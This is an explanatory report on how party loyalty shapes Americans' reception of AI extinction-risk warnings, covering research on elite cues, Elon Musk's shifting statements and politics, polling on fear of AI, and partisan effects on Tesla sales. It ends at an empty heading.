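# Party loyalty and the reception of AI risk warnings from Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton and others

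## How party loyalty affects whom people believe

For more than a decade, scientists, executives and politicians have publicly warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Many of them have well-known political views. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, spent heavily to elect Donald Trump in 2024. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, is a public critic of Trump. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's chief strategist, have both issued warnings, as have Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who head the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Americans who hear a warning from one of these people often associate the speaker with a political party.

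Political scientists studied that combination on welfare, immigration and war long before pollsters asked about AI. They use the term "elite cue" for a prominent person's position on an issue, which other people use as a shortcut when they form their own opinion. An in-party messenger is a speaker whom the listener associates with their own party, and an out-party messenger is one they associate with the opposing party. In 2025, Musk was an in-party messenger to most Republicans and an out-party messenger to most Democrats.

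Liking a speaker is different from being persuaded by them. Pollsters measure liking with net favourability, the percentage who view a person favourably minus the percentage who view them unfavourably, so someone with 40% favourable and 55% unfavourable scores −15. Uptake is a change in belief about AI risk or in support for a policy. A Republican can admire Musk without sharing his fears about AI, and a Democrat who dislikes him may have long shared them. Belief and policy support can also differ, since a person may think AI is dangerous but not trust the government to regulate it.

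### Why people borrow opinions

Hardly anyone can check for themselves whether a future AI system would escape human control, so most people have to rely on someone else's judgment. The political scientist John Zaller gives the standard account of how they do this in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992).

In Zaller's account, a person first has to receive a message, which means coming across it and understanding it. People who follow politics closely receive more messages. They then accept a message or resist it. People resist arguments that clash with their political leanings, but only when they know enough to notice the clash, and very often they notice it because of who is speaking. A Republican who hears a senator call for limits on AI without knowing the senator's party has no partisan reason to resist. Whatever a person accepts goes into memory as what Zaller calls a consideration,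 a reason for leaning one way on an issue. Most people hold considerations on both sides. When a pollster asks a question, they sample the considerations that come most readily to mind and answer from the balance, rather than recalling a finished opinion.

A speaker's identity can therefore affect whether a person stores a warning in memory. Naming the speaker in a survey question can also bias which remembered ideas the person draws on when answering a few seconds later, though this effect may be gone by the following week.

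Since the work of Carl Hovland's group at Yale in the early 1950s, psychologists have divided a speaker's credibility into expertise (whether the speaker is in a position to know) and trustworthiness (whether the speaker would honestly tell you). Party most obviously affects judgments of trustworthiness. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen argued in *Party Over Policy* (2003) that people assume members of their own group share their values, and so treat the group's judgment as a guide to what someone like them ought to think.

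Party loyalty affects whom people consider expert, even on subjects unrelated to politics. In *Epistemic Spillovers*, a 2019 experiment by Joseph Marks and colleagues, participants learned other people's political opinions and how well those people sorted geometric shapes into categories. Participants wrongly concluded that the politically like-minded were better at sorting shapes, and went to them for advice. Even a scientist with a Nobel Prize is therefore unlikely to escape this bias completely.

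### Party labels against policy content

Claims about how strong party cues can be usually start with Cohen's experiments. He recruited American college students with firm partisan views who also felt strongly about welfare. In the first study, 48 liberals and 31 conservatives read what looked like a newspaper report on a state welfare proposal. One version of the plan offered a family with one child almost $800 a month, full medical insurance, food stamps, job training and two years of college tuition. The other paid $250 a month, stopped after a year and a half and offered little else. No real American programme was as generous as the first or as harsh as the second. Cohen also varied which party was said to back the plan, telling half the students that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported it, and telling the other half the reverse.

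The students then rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

| What the report described | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats back the generous plan | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Democrats back the harsh plan | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Republicans back the generous plan | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Republicans back the harsh plan | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Liberals preferred a harsh plan with Democratic backing to a generous one with Republican backing, by almost two points on a seven-point scale. Party backing moved the average rating across both plans from 3.15 to 5.46 among liberals and from 2.69 to 5.49 among conservatives. The content of the plan had no direct effect on either group.

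A second study, with 54 liberals, showed that students could tell the plans apart and cared about the difference. With no party information, they preferred the generous plan to the harsh one, 4.75 to 3.31. When Cohen told them that Democrats backed the harsh plan or that Republicans backed the generous one, they preferred the harsh plan, 5.00 to 3.20. Students who rated themselves knowledgeable about welfare reversed their preference as readily as the rest. In a third study, conservatives likewise followed their own party. The party labels did not make them read less carefully. They reported reading just as closely, and recalled about ten details of the plans, whether or not they had seen the parties' positions.

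Cohen argues that a party's endorsement changes what people think the policy is. They may assume that a job-training scheme teaches useful skills if Republicans support it, but that the same scheme gives money away if Democrats do. A fourth study supported this explanation. In it, the party label changed both the facts that students assumed about the policy and the moral values they saw in it. AI warnings leave a lot of room for this kind of interpretation, because the same sentence about losing control of machines can come across as sober science or as an excuse for government to take over an industry.

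The students denied that their party had swayed them. On a seven-point scale of influence, those in the first study rated the details of the proposal at 5.71 and their own philosophy of government at 5.88, but the beliefs of the typical Democrat or Republican at 3.25. They thought that other people, especially their opponents, followed the party line. This is a good reason to distrust any poll that asks people whether a celebrity's opinion would sway them.

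But party does not always outweigh substance. In 2011 the political scientist John Bullock reported two experiments that varied both what a policy would do and which party's politicians supported it. People who had even a modest amount of information about the policy gave the policy at least as much weight as the party cue, and the cue did not stop them from thinking about the policy. In an experiment published in 2009, Adam Berinsky asked 4,019 American adults about military intervention in South Korea. His results fall somewhere between Bullock's and Cohen's. Switching the parties from united opposition to united support raised support for intervention by 12% to 22%, and changing the reasons given and the likely casualties moved it by 5% to 12%.

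The amount of information cannot fully explain why Cohen's results differ from Bullock's, because Cohen's students had plenty of detail and ignored it. Cohen had also picked strongly partisan students, and the cue they saw, a 95% to 10% split in Congress, was unusually clear. More recent findings are closer to Bullock's. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes a study in which Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, found that clear policy information made people less likely to follow partisan cues. Urging people to think harder had no measurable effect. This evidence suggests that a speaker's party should matter more when a warning is only an assertion that AI might kill everyone than when it comes with a description of a particular law and what the law would require.

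### Leaders who repel

In Cohen's main experiments, students learned both parties' positions at the same time, so it is impossible to tell whether liberals were moving towards the Democrats or away from the Republicans. The distinction matters to a campaigner choosing a spokesman. If in-party messengers attract people as strongly as out-party messengers repel them, a partisan speaker gains about as much support on one side as he loses on the other. If repulsion is stronger, almost any partisan speaker loses more support than he gains.

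Nicholson (2012), in *Polarizing Cues*, used the 2008 presidential election to separate the two. According to the American Journal of Political Science's *Polarizing Cues* (2014), an account for general readers, Nicholson asked people about immigration reform and help with housing foreclosures, on which Barack Obama and John McCain had taken the same positions. A control group saw only the policy. A second group also read that Obama supported it, and a third that McCain did. Nicholson then compared partisans who had seen a name with members of the same party who had not.

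McCain's endorsement turned Democrats against a policy without raising support among Republicans, and Obama's turned Republicans against a policy without raising support among Democrats. Moving away from a position because a disliked person holds it is called backlash. In a further experiment in *Polarizing Cues*, an endorsement from George W. Bush, then president, also pushed Democrats away and left Republicans unmoved. Nicholson compared named leaders with plain party labels as well, and concluded that the politicians, rather than the labels, repelled people.

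That last result is the most suggestive for AI, where nearly all the messengers are individuals with strong public images and the parties themselves have said much less. Still, the failure of in-party leaders to persuade may not generalize. Democrats in the autumn of 2008 may have already assumed that Obama supported the policy, in which case they learned nothing new from the survey. Later experiments on Trump's cues also bear on how far Republicans will follow a leader.

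### Holding the speech fixed

Outside an experiment, a speaker's influence is very hard to detect. If Republicans agree with Trump on some question, they may have followed him, or he may have read the polls and followed them. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023) point out in *Is it the Message or the Messenger?* that both explanations produce identical data. To separate them, they kept the words the same and changed who said them.

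They took televised addresses on immigration by Obama, from November 2014, and Trump, from January 2019. Each speech offered some immigrants protection and promised tougher enforcement, so the researchers could cut a pro-immigrant and an anti-immigrant excerpt from each. They hired a voice actor to record the same four excerpts. Some participants heard the president, and others heard the actor and were told only that the excerpt came from a presidential speech. A control group heard nothing. The researchers also played two more groups a recording of Obama or Trump pardoning a Thanksgiving turkey, and found that the sound of a president alone does not shift views on immigration. The final sample of 7,125 Democrats and 5,974 Republicans took part in October and November 2020 and answered 16 questions, which the researchers averaged into an index from 0 to 1.

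The three main conditions give two quantities. The message effect is the change in opinion that the content causes when no speaker is named. The messenger effect is the change that comes from who delivers the message, with its content held fixed. Afrouzi and colleagues define them so that they add up exactly. Write P for a listener's score on the index:

ln[(1 + P named) / (1 + P none)] = ln[(1 + P anonymous) / (1 + P none)] + ln[(1 + P named) / (1 + P anonymous)]

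The left side is the total effect of hearing the president, compared with hearing nothing. The first term on the right is the message effect and the second is the messenger effect. Logarithms turn the ratios into a sum, and the added 1 keeps people with a score of zero in the calculation.

Hearing a president deliver a speech moved opinion by roughly 2% to 8% in the direction of the speech, and in nearly all cases most of the shift came from the words. Hearing an actor's version produced significant shifts of 2% to 5% in seven of the eight combinations of speech and party. The speaker's identity added to the effect in only two of the eight, and in both a leader was telling his own side something it did not expect from him. Republicans who heard Trump deliver the pro-immigrant excerpt moved by 6.9%, and his identity accounted for 60% of the change. Democrats who heard Obama deliver the anti-immigrant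 excerpt moved by 7.6%, and his identity accounted for 44% of the change.

The researchers' model explains why. A source adds persuasion when the following product is positive:

(1 − probability of this speaker, given the message) × (belief if this speaker said it − belief if someone else did)

The first factor is surprise. If everyone would have guessed that Trump gave the tough speech, learning that he did adds nothing. The second is reliability, or how much more weight the listener gives to this speaker than to others. A speaker needs both because the factors multiply. A trusted leader who repeats the party line isn't surprising, and an opponent who says something startling isn't considered reliable. Cohen came across a similar effect in his first study, where each party was more persuasive when it backed the plan that people would not expect it to back.

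Nicholson found that out-party leaders push people away, but Afrouzi and colleagues found that the opposing president's identity made no significant difference in either direction. One likely reason is that the studies gave people different amounts of content. A respondent who reads a line of policy and a name has little but the name to go on, while a listener who hears several paragraphs of a speech can also judge what it says, which was Bullock's point.

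People who heard the actor could still guess the original speaker, and they guessed right more often for the predictable excerpts. When they guessed Trump, some of his influence was already present in the "anonymous" condition, so the measured messenger effect is too small. An unsigned warning about AI may have the same problem if readers assume it came from Musk or a Silicon Valley executive.

### An invented example

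In this invented example, researchers ask Americans whether they support an AI safety law. One group sees no message, a second reads an anonymous warning, and a third reads the same warning attributed to a well-known person whom Republicans like and Democrats do not.

| Support for the law (invented figures) | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 50% | 50% |
| Anonymous warning | 56% | 56% |
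| Same warning, named speaker | 58% | 51% |

The message effect is +6 points (56 minus 50) in both parties. The messenger effect is +2 points among Republicans (58 minus 56) and −5 points among Democrats (51 minus 56). The partisan messenger gap is the Republican messenger effect minus the Democratic one, or 2 − (−5) = 7 points.

Democrats in this example show backlash, because naming the speaker reduced the warning's effect on them by five points. They still end up one point above where they began, so the speaker's politics weakened the warning but did not turn Democrats against AI safety.

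The anonymous group is expensive, and researchers often leave it out. Leaving it out here would not change the gap, because compared with no message, Republicans rose by 8 points and Democrats by 1, which is still a difference of 7. But this is true only because the anonymous warning moved both parties equally. If it had instead taken Republicans to 52% and Democrats to 59%, with the other figures unchanged, the messenger effects would be +6 and −8, and the true gap would be 14 points. A study without the anonymous group would still report 7.

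Sample size also matters, because the gap is a difference between two differences and so combines the sampling errors of four percentages. When support is near 50% and each of the four groups has n people, the standard error of the gap is about 1/√n. With 500 people in each group, that is 4.5 points, and the 95% margin of error is nearly 9 points. A real gap of 7 points would usually not be statistically significant. Reducing the margin to 7 points takes nearly 800 people per group, or more than 3,100 in all. A null result from an experiment on AI messengers is therefore weak evidence unless the experiment is large.

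### Issues without a party line

The evidence so far suggests that cues should have the most influence on subjects where the parties have not yet settled on a position. American partisans already have many reasons for their views on abortion and know what each side thinks, so one more politician's view changes little. Cohen makes ambiguity a condition of group influence because an endorsement cannot redefine a policy whose merits and moral meaning are already fixed in people's minds. Afrouzi and colleagues similarly note that on new issues, such as a pandemic in its early stages, people have not yet formed expectations about leaders' positions, so a trusted leader can still surprise them.

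People can change their minds about unfamiliar subjects. In *Exploring the direct and indirect effects of elite influence on public opinion*, Santoro, Assaf and colleagues (2021) chose space policy in 2017 because few people had strong feelings about it. They gave 358 members of student organisations a series of statements favouring either government or private investment in space, and found a significant effect on the students' attitudes. Most students' views changed very little, however, and their friends' views had no detectable effect. The study varied the arguments but not the speaker's party, so it measured only the effect of the messages. It suggests that views on an unfamiliar subject are somewhat harder to change than one might expect.

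In late 2024, AI had not become a partisan fight, even though many people expected it to destroy jobs. To find out why, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024, just before the American presidential election. Parties gave AI little space in their platforms or on social media. The public was uneasy about AI and poorly informed about it. In the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce employment, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and only 24% could correctly say that chatbots work by prediction.

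The researchers showed the other respondents an optimistic, a pessimistic or a balanced statement about automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The optimistic and balanced statements also lowered willingness to sign a petition by about three points, and the pessimistic one did not raise it. Optimists tended to respond most to bad news, and pessimists to good news. The effects did not differ significantly by political ideology.

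Battiston and colleagues think this is one reason for the parties' silence. A party that wants an issue to divide voters gains little from AI, because its arguments on the subject move people towards the middle and dampen their enthusiasm. It was also still unclear who would gain or lose from AI in the long term, so it was hard for parties to know whose votes to seek.

The experiment is weaker evidence of what happens once famous partisans take sides. The researchers attributed the statements to a fictitious politician so that nobody would mistake them for a real leader's speech, so respondents had no party cue to follow or resist. The statements were also about jobs and wages, and a person who wants help for displaced workers may still find talk of human extinction absurd.

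Cohen names a second condition for group influence, which can offset the effect of ambiguity: the group has to seem relevant to the question. If Americans in 2024 thought of AI as a matter for engineers, a speaker's party might have had little influence on them, however unsettled their own views were. Party cues would then be strongest when people have begun to see an issue as political but do not yet know which side is theirs.

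Opinions on such an issue may not last long either. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 people again about two months later, the differences between readers of the various statements had disappeared.

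## Elon Musk's warnings before and after his turn to the Republicans

Elon Musk warned about AI for years before most Americans linked him with a party, and he kept doing so after he became one of the Republicans' largest donors. If people take their opinions from their own side, his change of politics should have led Republicans to share his fear and Democrats to discount it.

### From alarm to resignation

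In October 2014 Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon". He said AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and that he was inclined to favour regulation. A year later he helped found OpenAI, which he intended as a counterweight to Google. A technology website has since republished the "demon" line as its quote of the day (Afifi-Sabet, 2026).

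His demands then became more specific. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In August 2024 he said California should probably pass SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

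By then Musk had his own AI company, xAI, which he had incorporated in the same month as the pause letter and announced that July. Critics suspected he wanted his rivals to stop so he could catch up. His support for SB 1047 is harder to explain that way, because the bill would have covered xAI too.

In October 2024, Musk told an investment conference in Riyadh that AI would most likely be great, but that there was perhaps a 10% to 20% chance "that it goes bad". Fortune (2024) pointed out that he was raising billions of dollars for xAI at the time. The following July, he said he would want to be there to see it even if AI turned out badly (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

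By 2026 Musk was no longer calling for AI development to stop. In July, Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor of The Economist, asked him whether humans would still be in control in ten years, and he said it was unlikely. This report counts that as an extinction warning because he was predicting a lasting loss of human control, but he presented it as good news. In the transcript published as *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he says that he could not stop AI if he wanted to, that people probably should not press a stop button even if they had one, and that his philosophy is now "let's enjoy the ride". Minton Beddoes twice raised the risk figure of 10% to 20%. He first replied that the risk was not zero, and the second time he talked about the heat death of the universe.

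The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* calls this optimism a choice that "conveniently serves his own interests", since his companies sell AI and robots. Musk still proposed a safeguard: leading laboratories, including Chinese ones, would get a week or two to inspect one another's new models before release and would report any dangers to the American and Chinese governments. Fortune (2026) noted that he wanted competitors rather than officials to do the reviewing.

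Musk told his biographer Walter Isaacson much the same in October. He said there was some chance that AI would threaten humanity's existence and that he could do nothing to stop it, according to the Russian news report *Маск* (Kolinichenko, 2026). In *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), Huxiu's edited Chinese version of the conversation, he says that no individual can halt a global race, so a person can only watch or take part, and someone who takes part may be able to correct the technology's course. *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* (Allen, 2026) reports that he also described AI and robots as the cure for the federal deficit in the same conversation.

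Musk's estimate of the danger does not seem to have fallen much since 2024, but he now asks for much less to be done about it. In 2023 he wanted a halt, in 2024 a law, and in July 2026 an arrangement among companies. He has not been entirely consistent in his resignation, since Kolinichenko also reports that he had recently endorsed the idea of slowing AI development. Someone who relied on Musk for their view of AI in 2026 could reasonably have concluded that it might end humanity and that there was no point in supporting a policy about it.

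### His politics over the same years

Musk has said he voted for Democratic presidential candidates up to and including Joe Biden. In May 2022, a month after offering to buy Twitter, he said he would vote Republican from then on. He completed the purchase that October, laid off much of the staff and loosened the rules on what users could post. He endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024 and spent close to $300 million on that year's elections. In early 2025 he ran the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which cut federal staff and spending.

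| Year | Musk on AI | Musk in politics |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | "Summoning the demon" | No strong public link to either party |
| 2022 | No major new warning | Says he will vote Republican (May); completes purchase of Twitter (October) |
| 2023 | Signs pause letter (March); announces xAI (July) | Hosts the launch of Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign on Twitter (May) |
| 2024 | Supports SB 1047 (August); gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI goes bad (October) | Endorses Trump (July) and pays for much of the campaign |
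| 2025 | Would want to see AI arrive even if it proved bad (July) | Runs DOGE; breaks with Trump (June); proposes a third party (July) |
| 2026 | "Enjoy the ride" (July); cannot stop it (October) | Gives Republicans $474 million; says "I'm not MAGA" (November) |

As the table shows, Musk called for California to pass SB 1047, a state AI safety bill, six weeks after he endorsed Trump. For a short time, he was a hero to Republicans and was also calling for regulation of his own industry, in a state that Democrats run. Afrouzi and colleagues found that a speaker's identity matters most when a trusted leader says something his own side does not expect, and this was about as close as Musk came to doing that. But he made the call in a single post, and most voters outside California had probably never heard of the bill.

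Musk and Trump fell out in June 2025 over the president's tax and spending bill, and insulted each other online for days. They later reconciled, at least in public. Trump gave Musk the National Medal of Science in October 2026, and Musk gave Republican candidates $474 million in the 2026 election cycle, according to Thompson (2026), in *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Truth Behind Musk’s MAGA Snub*. Two weeks after the midterm elections, Musk told a New York Times conference that he was not MAGA, if that meant "blind adherence" to Republican policies, and spoke warmly of the Democrat who had just won the governorship of Texas. The CNN analyst Harry Enten, quoted by Thompson, attributed this to the MAGA movement's poor polling, with its net favourability having dropped to −41 in October. But Musk had been moving that way for some months. In July he had told The Economist "I got carried away,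 frankly" about his political involvement, and he described his views as "very centrist" in remarks quoted in Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026).

### Who liked him, and when

The Dispatch, a conservative news site, hosts a file of figures from eight polls on Musk's popularity by party. The file does not include the pollster's name.

| Musk's net favourability | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
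|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | +52 | +12 | −6 |
| May 2022 | +51 | +10 | −27 |
| October 2022 | +35 | +12 | −23 |
| January 2023 | +46 | +5 | −45 |
| February 2023 | +41 | +7 | −39 |
| November 2024 | +68 | 0 | −60 |
| January 2025 | +57 | −14 | −54 |
| February 2025 | +59 | −18 | −69 |

As Musk moved toward the Republicans, opinion of him changed most among Democrats. From the first poll to the last, he lost 63 points among Democrats and gained 7 among Republicans. The share of Democrats with a very unfavourable view of him rose from 12% to 68%. Republicans already liked him in April 2022, before he had said he would vote for them, and apart from a peak around Trump's victory, they never liked him much more than that.

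NBC's polls, which start earlier, suggest a larger Republican gain. Between August 2021 and March 2025, the share of Republicans with a positive view of Musk rose from 30% to 75%, and the share of Democrats with a negative view rose from 28% to 92%. In 2021, about half of each party had neither a positive nor a negative view. Musk may have won over many Republicans in the months before April 2022, or NBC may have given people an easier way to say they had no opinion. Either way, he was barely a partisan figure in mid-2021 and plainly one by early 2023. When he signed the pause letter in March 2023, Democrats who disliked him already outnumbered those who liked him by around 40 points, so only his older warnings reached both parties before they associated him with politics.

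Musk's quarrel with Trump showed how much his standing among Republicans depended on the president. In YouGov polls for The Economist, reported in The Hill's *Musk favorability among Republicans drops after Trump feud*, the share of Republicans who viewed Musk favourably fell from 76% to 67% in a week, and the share who viewed him unfavourably rose from 18% to 28%. Asked whose side they were on, 74% of Republicans chose Trump and 6% chose Musk. Fighting Trump did not improve Musk's standing among Democrats either, and his net rating with them fell from −65 to −77.

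Other pollsters found a smaller change. AP-NORC's *Many hold unfavorable impressions of Musk and Tesla* (2025), based on a poll taken over almost the same days, found that opinion of Musk was about the same as in April. The Associated Press' *Republican enthusiasm for Musk cools after his feud with Trump* (2025) added that fewer Republicans now had a "very" favourable view of him. Morning Consult (2025) also recorded a modest drop, mainly among Republican voters. The Republicans who cooled on Musk mostly moved from a very favourable view of him to a somewhat favourable one.

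A month later, YouGov asked Republicans to compare Trump and Musk. 70% said Trump's political views were closer to their own, and 7% said Musk's were. More Republicans credited Musk than Trump with intelligence far above average (53% to 42%), but about three-quarters called Trump honest and trustworthy, far more than said so of Musk. These answers fit the old division of credibility into expertise and trustworthiness well. Many Republicans think Musk is in a position to know about AI, but fewer are sure he would tell them the truth.

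His overall rating has since fallen, from −7.9 in March 2025 to −18.6 in March 2026 in the polling average from Silver Bulletin's *How popular is Elon Musk?* The average has no breakdown by party, so the fall could have come from Republicans who sided with Trump or from independents. Musk may therefore no longer be as much of an in-party messenger to Republicans as he was in February 2025.

### Fear of AI moved the other way

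YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides the best test of the simple prediction. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI might wipe out humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%.

The prediction was wrong about both groups. Conservatives' concern fell by one point, effectively no change, when it was supposed to rise as they warmed to Musk. Liberals' concern rose by 19 points, even though they were expected to dismiss a warning associated with a man they had come to detest. Conservatives went from being 3 points more worried than liberals to 17 points less worried, a 20-point shift in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

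Other surveys found smaller differences between the parties. YouGov also asked about the danger that any technology, including AI, might end the human race, and 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. On the milder question of AI in daily life, Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats since 2021, but by June 2025 the parties were level at about 50%, according to a Pew Research Center analysis reproduced in the prorevnews blog post *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Clearer Thinking, a group that studies reasoning and decisions, found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI in data from October 2025. The large gap may therefore be recent or specific to questions about extinction. None of these surveys shows Republicans becoming more concerned than Democrats as Musk's standing with Democrats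 collapsed, so none supports the prediction.

It would be a mistake to conclude either that Musk had no influence or that he frightened liberals, because all Americans were exposed to him over the same three years. An experiment can include a group that hears the warning without his name, but there is no comparable group of Americans for whom he stayed out of politics.

The timing is also a problem. Democrats' opinion of Musk fell by 39 points between April 2022 and January 2023, and by another 24 over the next two years. If his politics spoiled the warning for Democrats, much of the damage should have come before YouGov's first reading. But that reading is itself weak evidence against the prediction. In 2023 Republicans liked Musk, Democrats did not, he had just signed a famous letter, and the two sides were almost equally worried. YouGov's trend also compares liberals with conservatives,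 while most polls of Musk compare Democrats with Republicans, and these groups overlap heavily but are not the same.

The polls are also hard to interpret because Musk's message changed. He expressed alarm in 2023 and cheerful acceptance in 2026, so any conservatives who followed him might report no more concern at the end than at the start. Liberals who reacted against everything he said would have had reason to worry when he announced that people should enjoy the ride. A strong Musk effect could therefore produce the pattern that YouGov found. I doubt that many people follow his interviews closely enough for this to explain much of a 19-point rise, but two polls three years apart cannot rule it out.

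Between 2023 and 2026, AI systems also became far more capable, the heads of several AI companies drew close to the Trump administration, and many other people issued warnings. Familiarity with AI is a less promising explanation for why conservatives might have calmed down. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 28% of very conservative Americans regularly used AI, compared with 18% of very liberal ones. But in an earlier YouGov survey on causes of extinction, 63% of frequent users were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. If that relationship still held, heavier use should have raised conservatives' concern.

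### Why his warnings might not have moved his admirers

The most mundane explanation is that few people noticed the warnings. Morning Consult (2025) put Musk's name recognition at 99%, and he has some 240 million followers on X (formerly Twitter). But his view of AI can only influence people who know what it is, and he is also outspoken about immigration, birth rates, free speech, government waste and Mars. Someone who knows him only for firing civil servants has received no cue about AI.

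Many Americans probably don't know what Musk thinks about AI, because they pay little attention to the subject even when they consider it dangerous. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken in May and June 2026. In it, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A pollster could check this cheaply by asking Americans what they think Musk believes about AI, and then seeing whether those who know his view differ from those who don't in how they see the risk.

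Another possibility is that Republicans did receive Musk's cue, but a stronger one cancelled its effect. The stronger cue most likely came from Trump, who has mostly promoted rapid AI development. Polls from the summer of 2025 suggest that Republicans would side with Trump over Musk. They preferred Trump by 74% to 6% in a personal quarrel and by 70% to 7% on political views. If Musk's warnings made conservatives more concerned and Trump's enthusiasm made them less concerned, the result would be roughly the flat trend that YouGov found. But the trend would also be flat if neither man had any effect, so researchers can test this explanation only by showing some people one cue without the other.

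Neither account explains why liberals' concern rose by 19 points. If they ignored Musk or never heard him, someone or something else raised it.

### A warner who also builds

A person who hears a warning from Musk learns that a well-informed man thinks AI is dangerous and that he is also building it. Listeners who dislike him may discount his opinion of the danger but grow more afraid of what he will do with the technology, so distrust of Musk can raise fear of AI.

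A small piece of invented arithmetic shows how this could work. Suppose a listener's fear that AI will end in disaster is the product of two judgments:

fear = (chance that AI becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity) × (chance that the people in charge would let the disaster happen)

In 2022 a hypothetical Democrat puts the first number at 50% and the second at 30%, so her fear, the product of the two, is 15%. She then comes to dislike Musk and takes his warnings less seriously, which lowers her first number to 40%. But she also now pictures people like him in charge, which raises her second number to 60% and her fear to 24%. With the first number down by a fifth, her fear would rise as long as the second went up by more than a quarter, to above 37.5%.

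A Republican who likes Musk may shift in the opposite direction on both judgments, taking the warning more seriously but also feeling safer because Musk is one of the people in charge. The two changes could roughly cancel out, so the same idea accounts for the rising line among liberals and the flat line among conservatives.

This is attractive but also suspect, because a product of two numbers that move in opposite directions can rise, fall or stay the same. The idea therefore fits almost any result unless someone measures the two judgments separately. A survey could ask in separate questions how powerful AI will become and how far people trust the companies developing it. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) offers slight support, since liberals found warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, who all run AI companies, fairly convincing and conservatives did not. But liberals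 may have been more willing to believe such a warning from anyone.

The idea also depends on liberals seeing AI as belonging to Musk and people like him. He owns one AI company among several, and ChatGPT, the best-known AI product, comes from a rival he has sued. Still, there is good evidence that people's opinions of Musk affect their opinions of at least one product they associate with him.

### What happened to Tesla

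Americans could easily express their view of Musk by buying or avoiding Teslas. Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025), in *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, asked how many sales the company had lost because of his politics. They used monthly registrations of every new electric and hybrid car in each American county, along with the county's 2020 and 2024 election results.

Tesla's sales could also have fallen because its range of cars was ageing and it had many new competitors, so the researchers looked at how the difference in sales between Democratic and Republican counties changed after October 2022, when Musk took over Twitter. This method usually assumes that, without Musk's politics, sales in the two kinds of county would have moved in parallel. The researchers found that this assumption was false. Before October 2022, Democratic counties had been buying more and more Teslas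 relative to Republican ones, probably because Democrats care more about the environment.

That upward trend was remarkably straight, however, so they extended it. Leaving out the adjustments for each county and for monthly changes in each state, the model is:

difference in Tesla purchases = constant + 0.147 × (months since the start) − 0.195 × (months since October 2022)

The difference is in new Teslas a month per 10,000 registered vehicles, between an imaginary county where everyone votes Democratic and one where everyone votes Republican. The last term is zero until October 2022. The gap grew by about 0.15 cars a month until then and shrank by about 0.05 a month afterwards. The researchers attribute the change in slope, −0.195, to Musk. By April 2025, 30 months later, this change had made the gap nearly six Teslas a month per 10,000 vehicles smaller than it would have been on the earlier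 trend.

In the same model, the slope for other electric and hybrid cars changed by +0.191, almost as much as Tesla's but in the opposite direction. For every 100 sales Tesla lost because of Musk, rivals gained about 98.

Their second method compares Teslas with other electric and hybrid cars in the same county and month, instead of relying on a straight line. It assumes only that Democrats and Republicans would otherwise have shifted between the two groups of cars in the same way, as they did before October 2022, especially in the last year of that period. Each customer who switches from Tesla to a rival lowers Tesla's sales by one and raises the rival's by one, so the comparison counts the loss twice, and the researchers halved the estimate.

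The two methods give similar estimates. Without Musk's partisan activities, Tesla would have sold between 1.02 and 1.26 million more cars in the United States from October 2022 to April 2025, or 67% to 83% more than it did. By the first quarter of 2025, monthly sales would have been about 150% higher.

I would treat the exact totals with some caution. The first method assumes that a trend would have continued unchanged for two and a half years, which seldom happens in a growing market. The second would count as Musk's effect any sales Tesla lost because its rivals' new models appealed especially to Democrats. Still, the timing is hard to put down to coincidence, since the reversal began soon after he bought Twitter and the decline seemed to speed up at the end of 2024, when he was campaigning with Trump.

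The researchers could not directly measure how Republicans responded, because their method detects only the difference between the parties. They assumed that the effect on Republicans was close to zero and used a YouGov poll from March 2025 to see how wrong this might be. Among people who had voted for the Democratic presidential candidate, 71% said Musk was at least part of the reason they did not own a Tesla or would not consider one, and 2% said he counted in Tesla's favour. Among Republican voters, 7% said he put them off and 3% said he attracted them. Adjusting for these answers changes the estimated loss by less than a tenth in either direction.

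Republicans viewed Musk favourably by a net margin of nearly 60 points, but hardly any of them wanted a Tesla because of him, so favourability alone is a poor guide to what a messenger's admirers will do. Gillingham and colleagues cite a psychological explanation from a separate survey project on attitudes to Tesla: people reject a thing for one feature they dislike more readily than they adopt it for one they like. Nicholson found the same imbalance in experiments on Obama and McCain.

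### Cars and warnings

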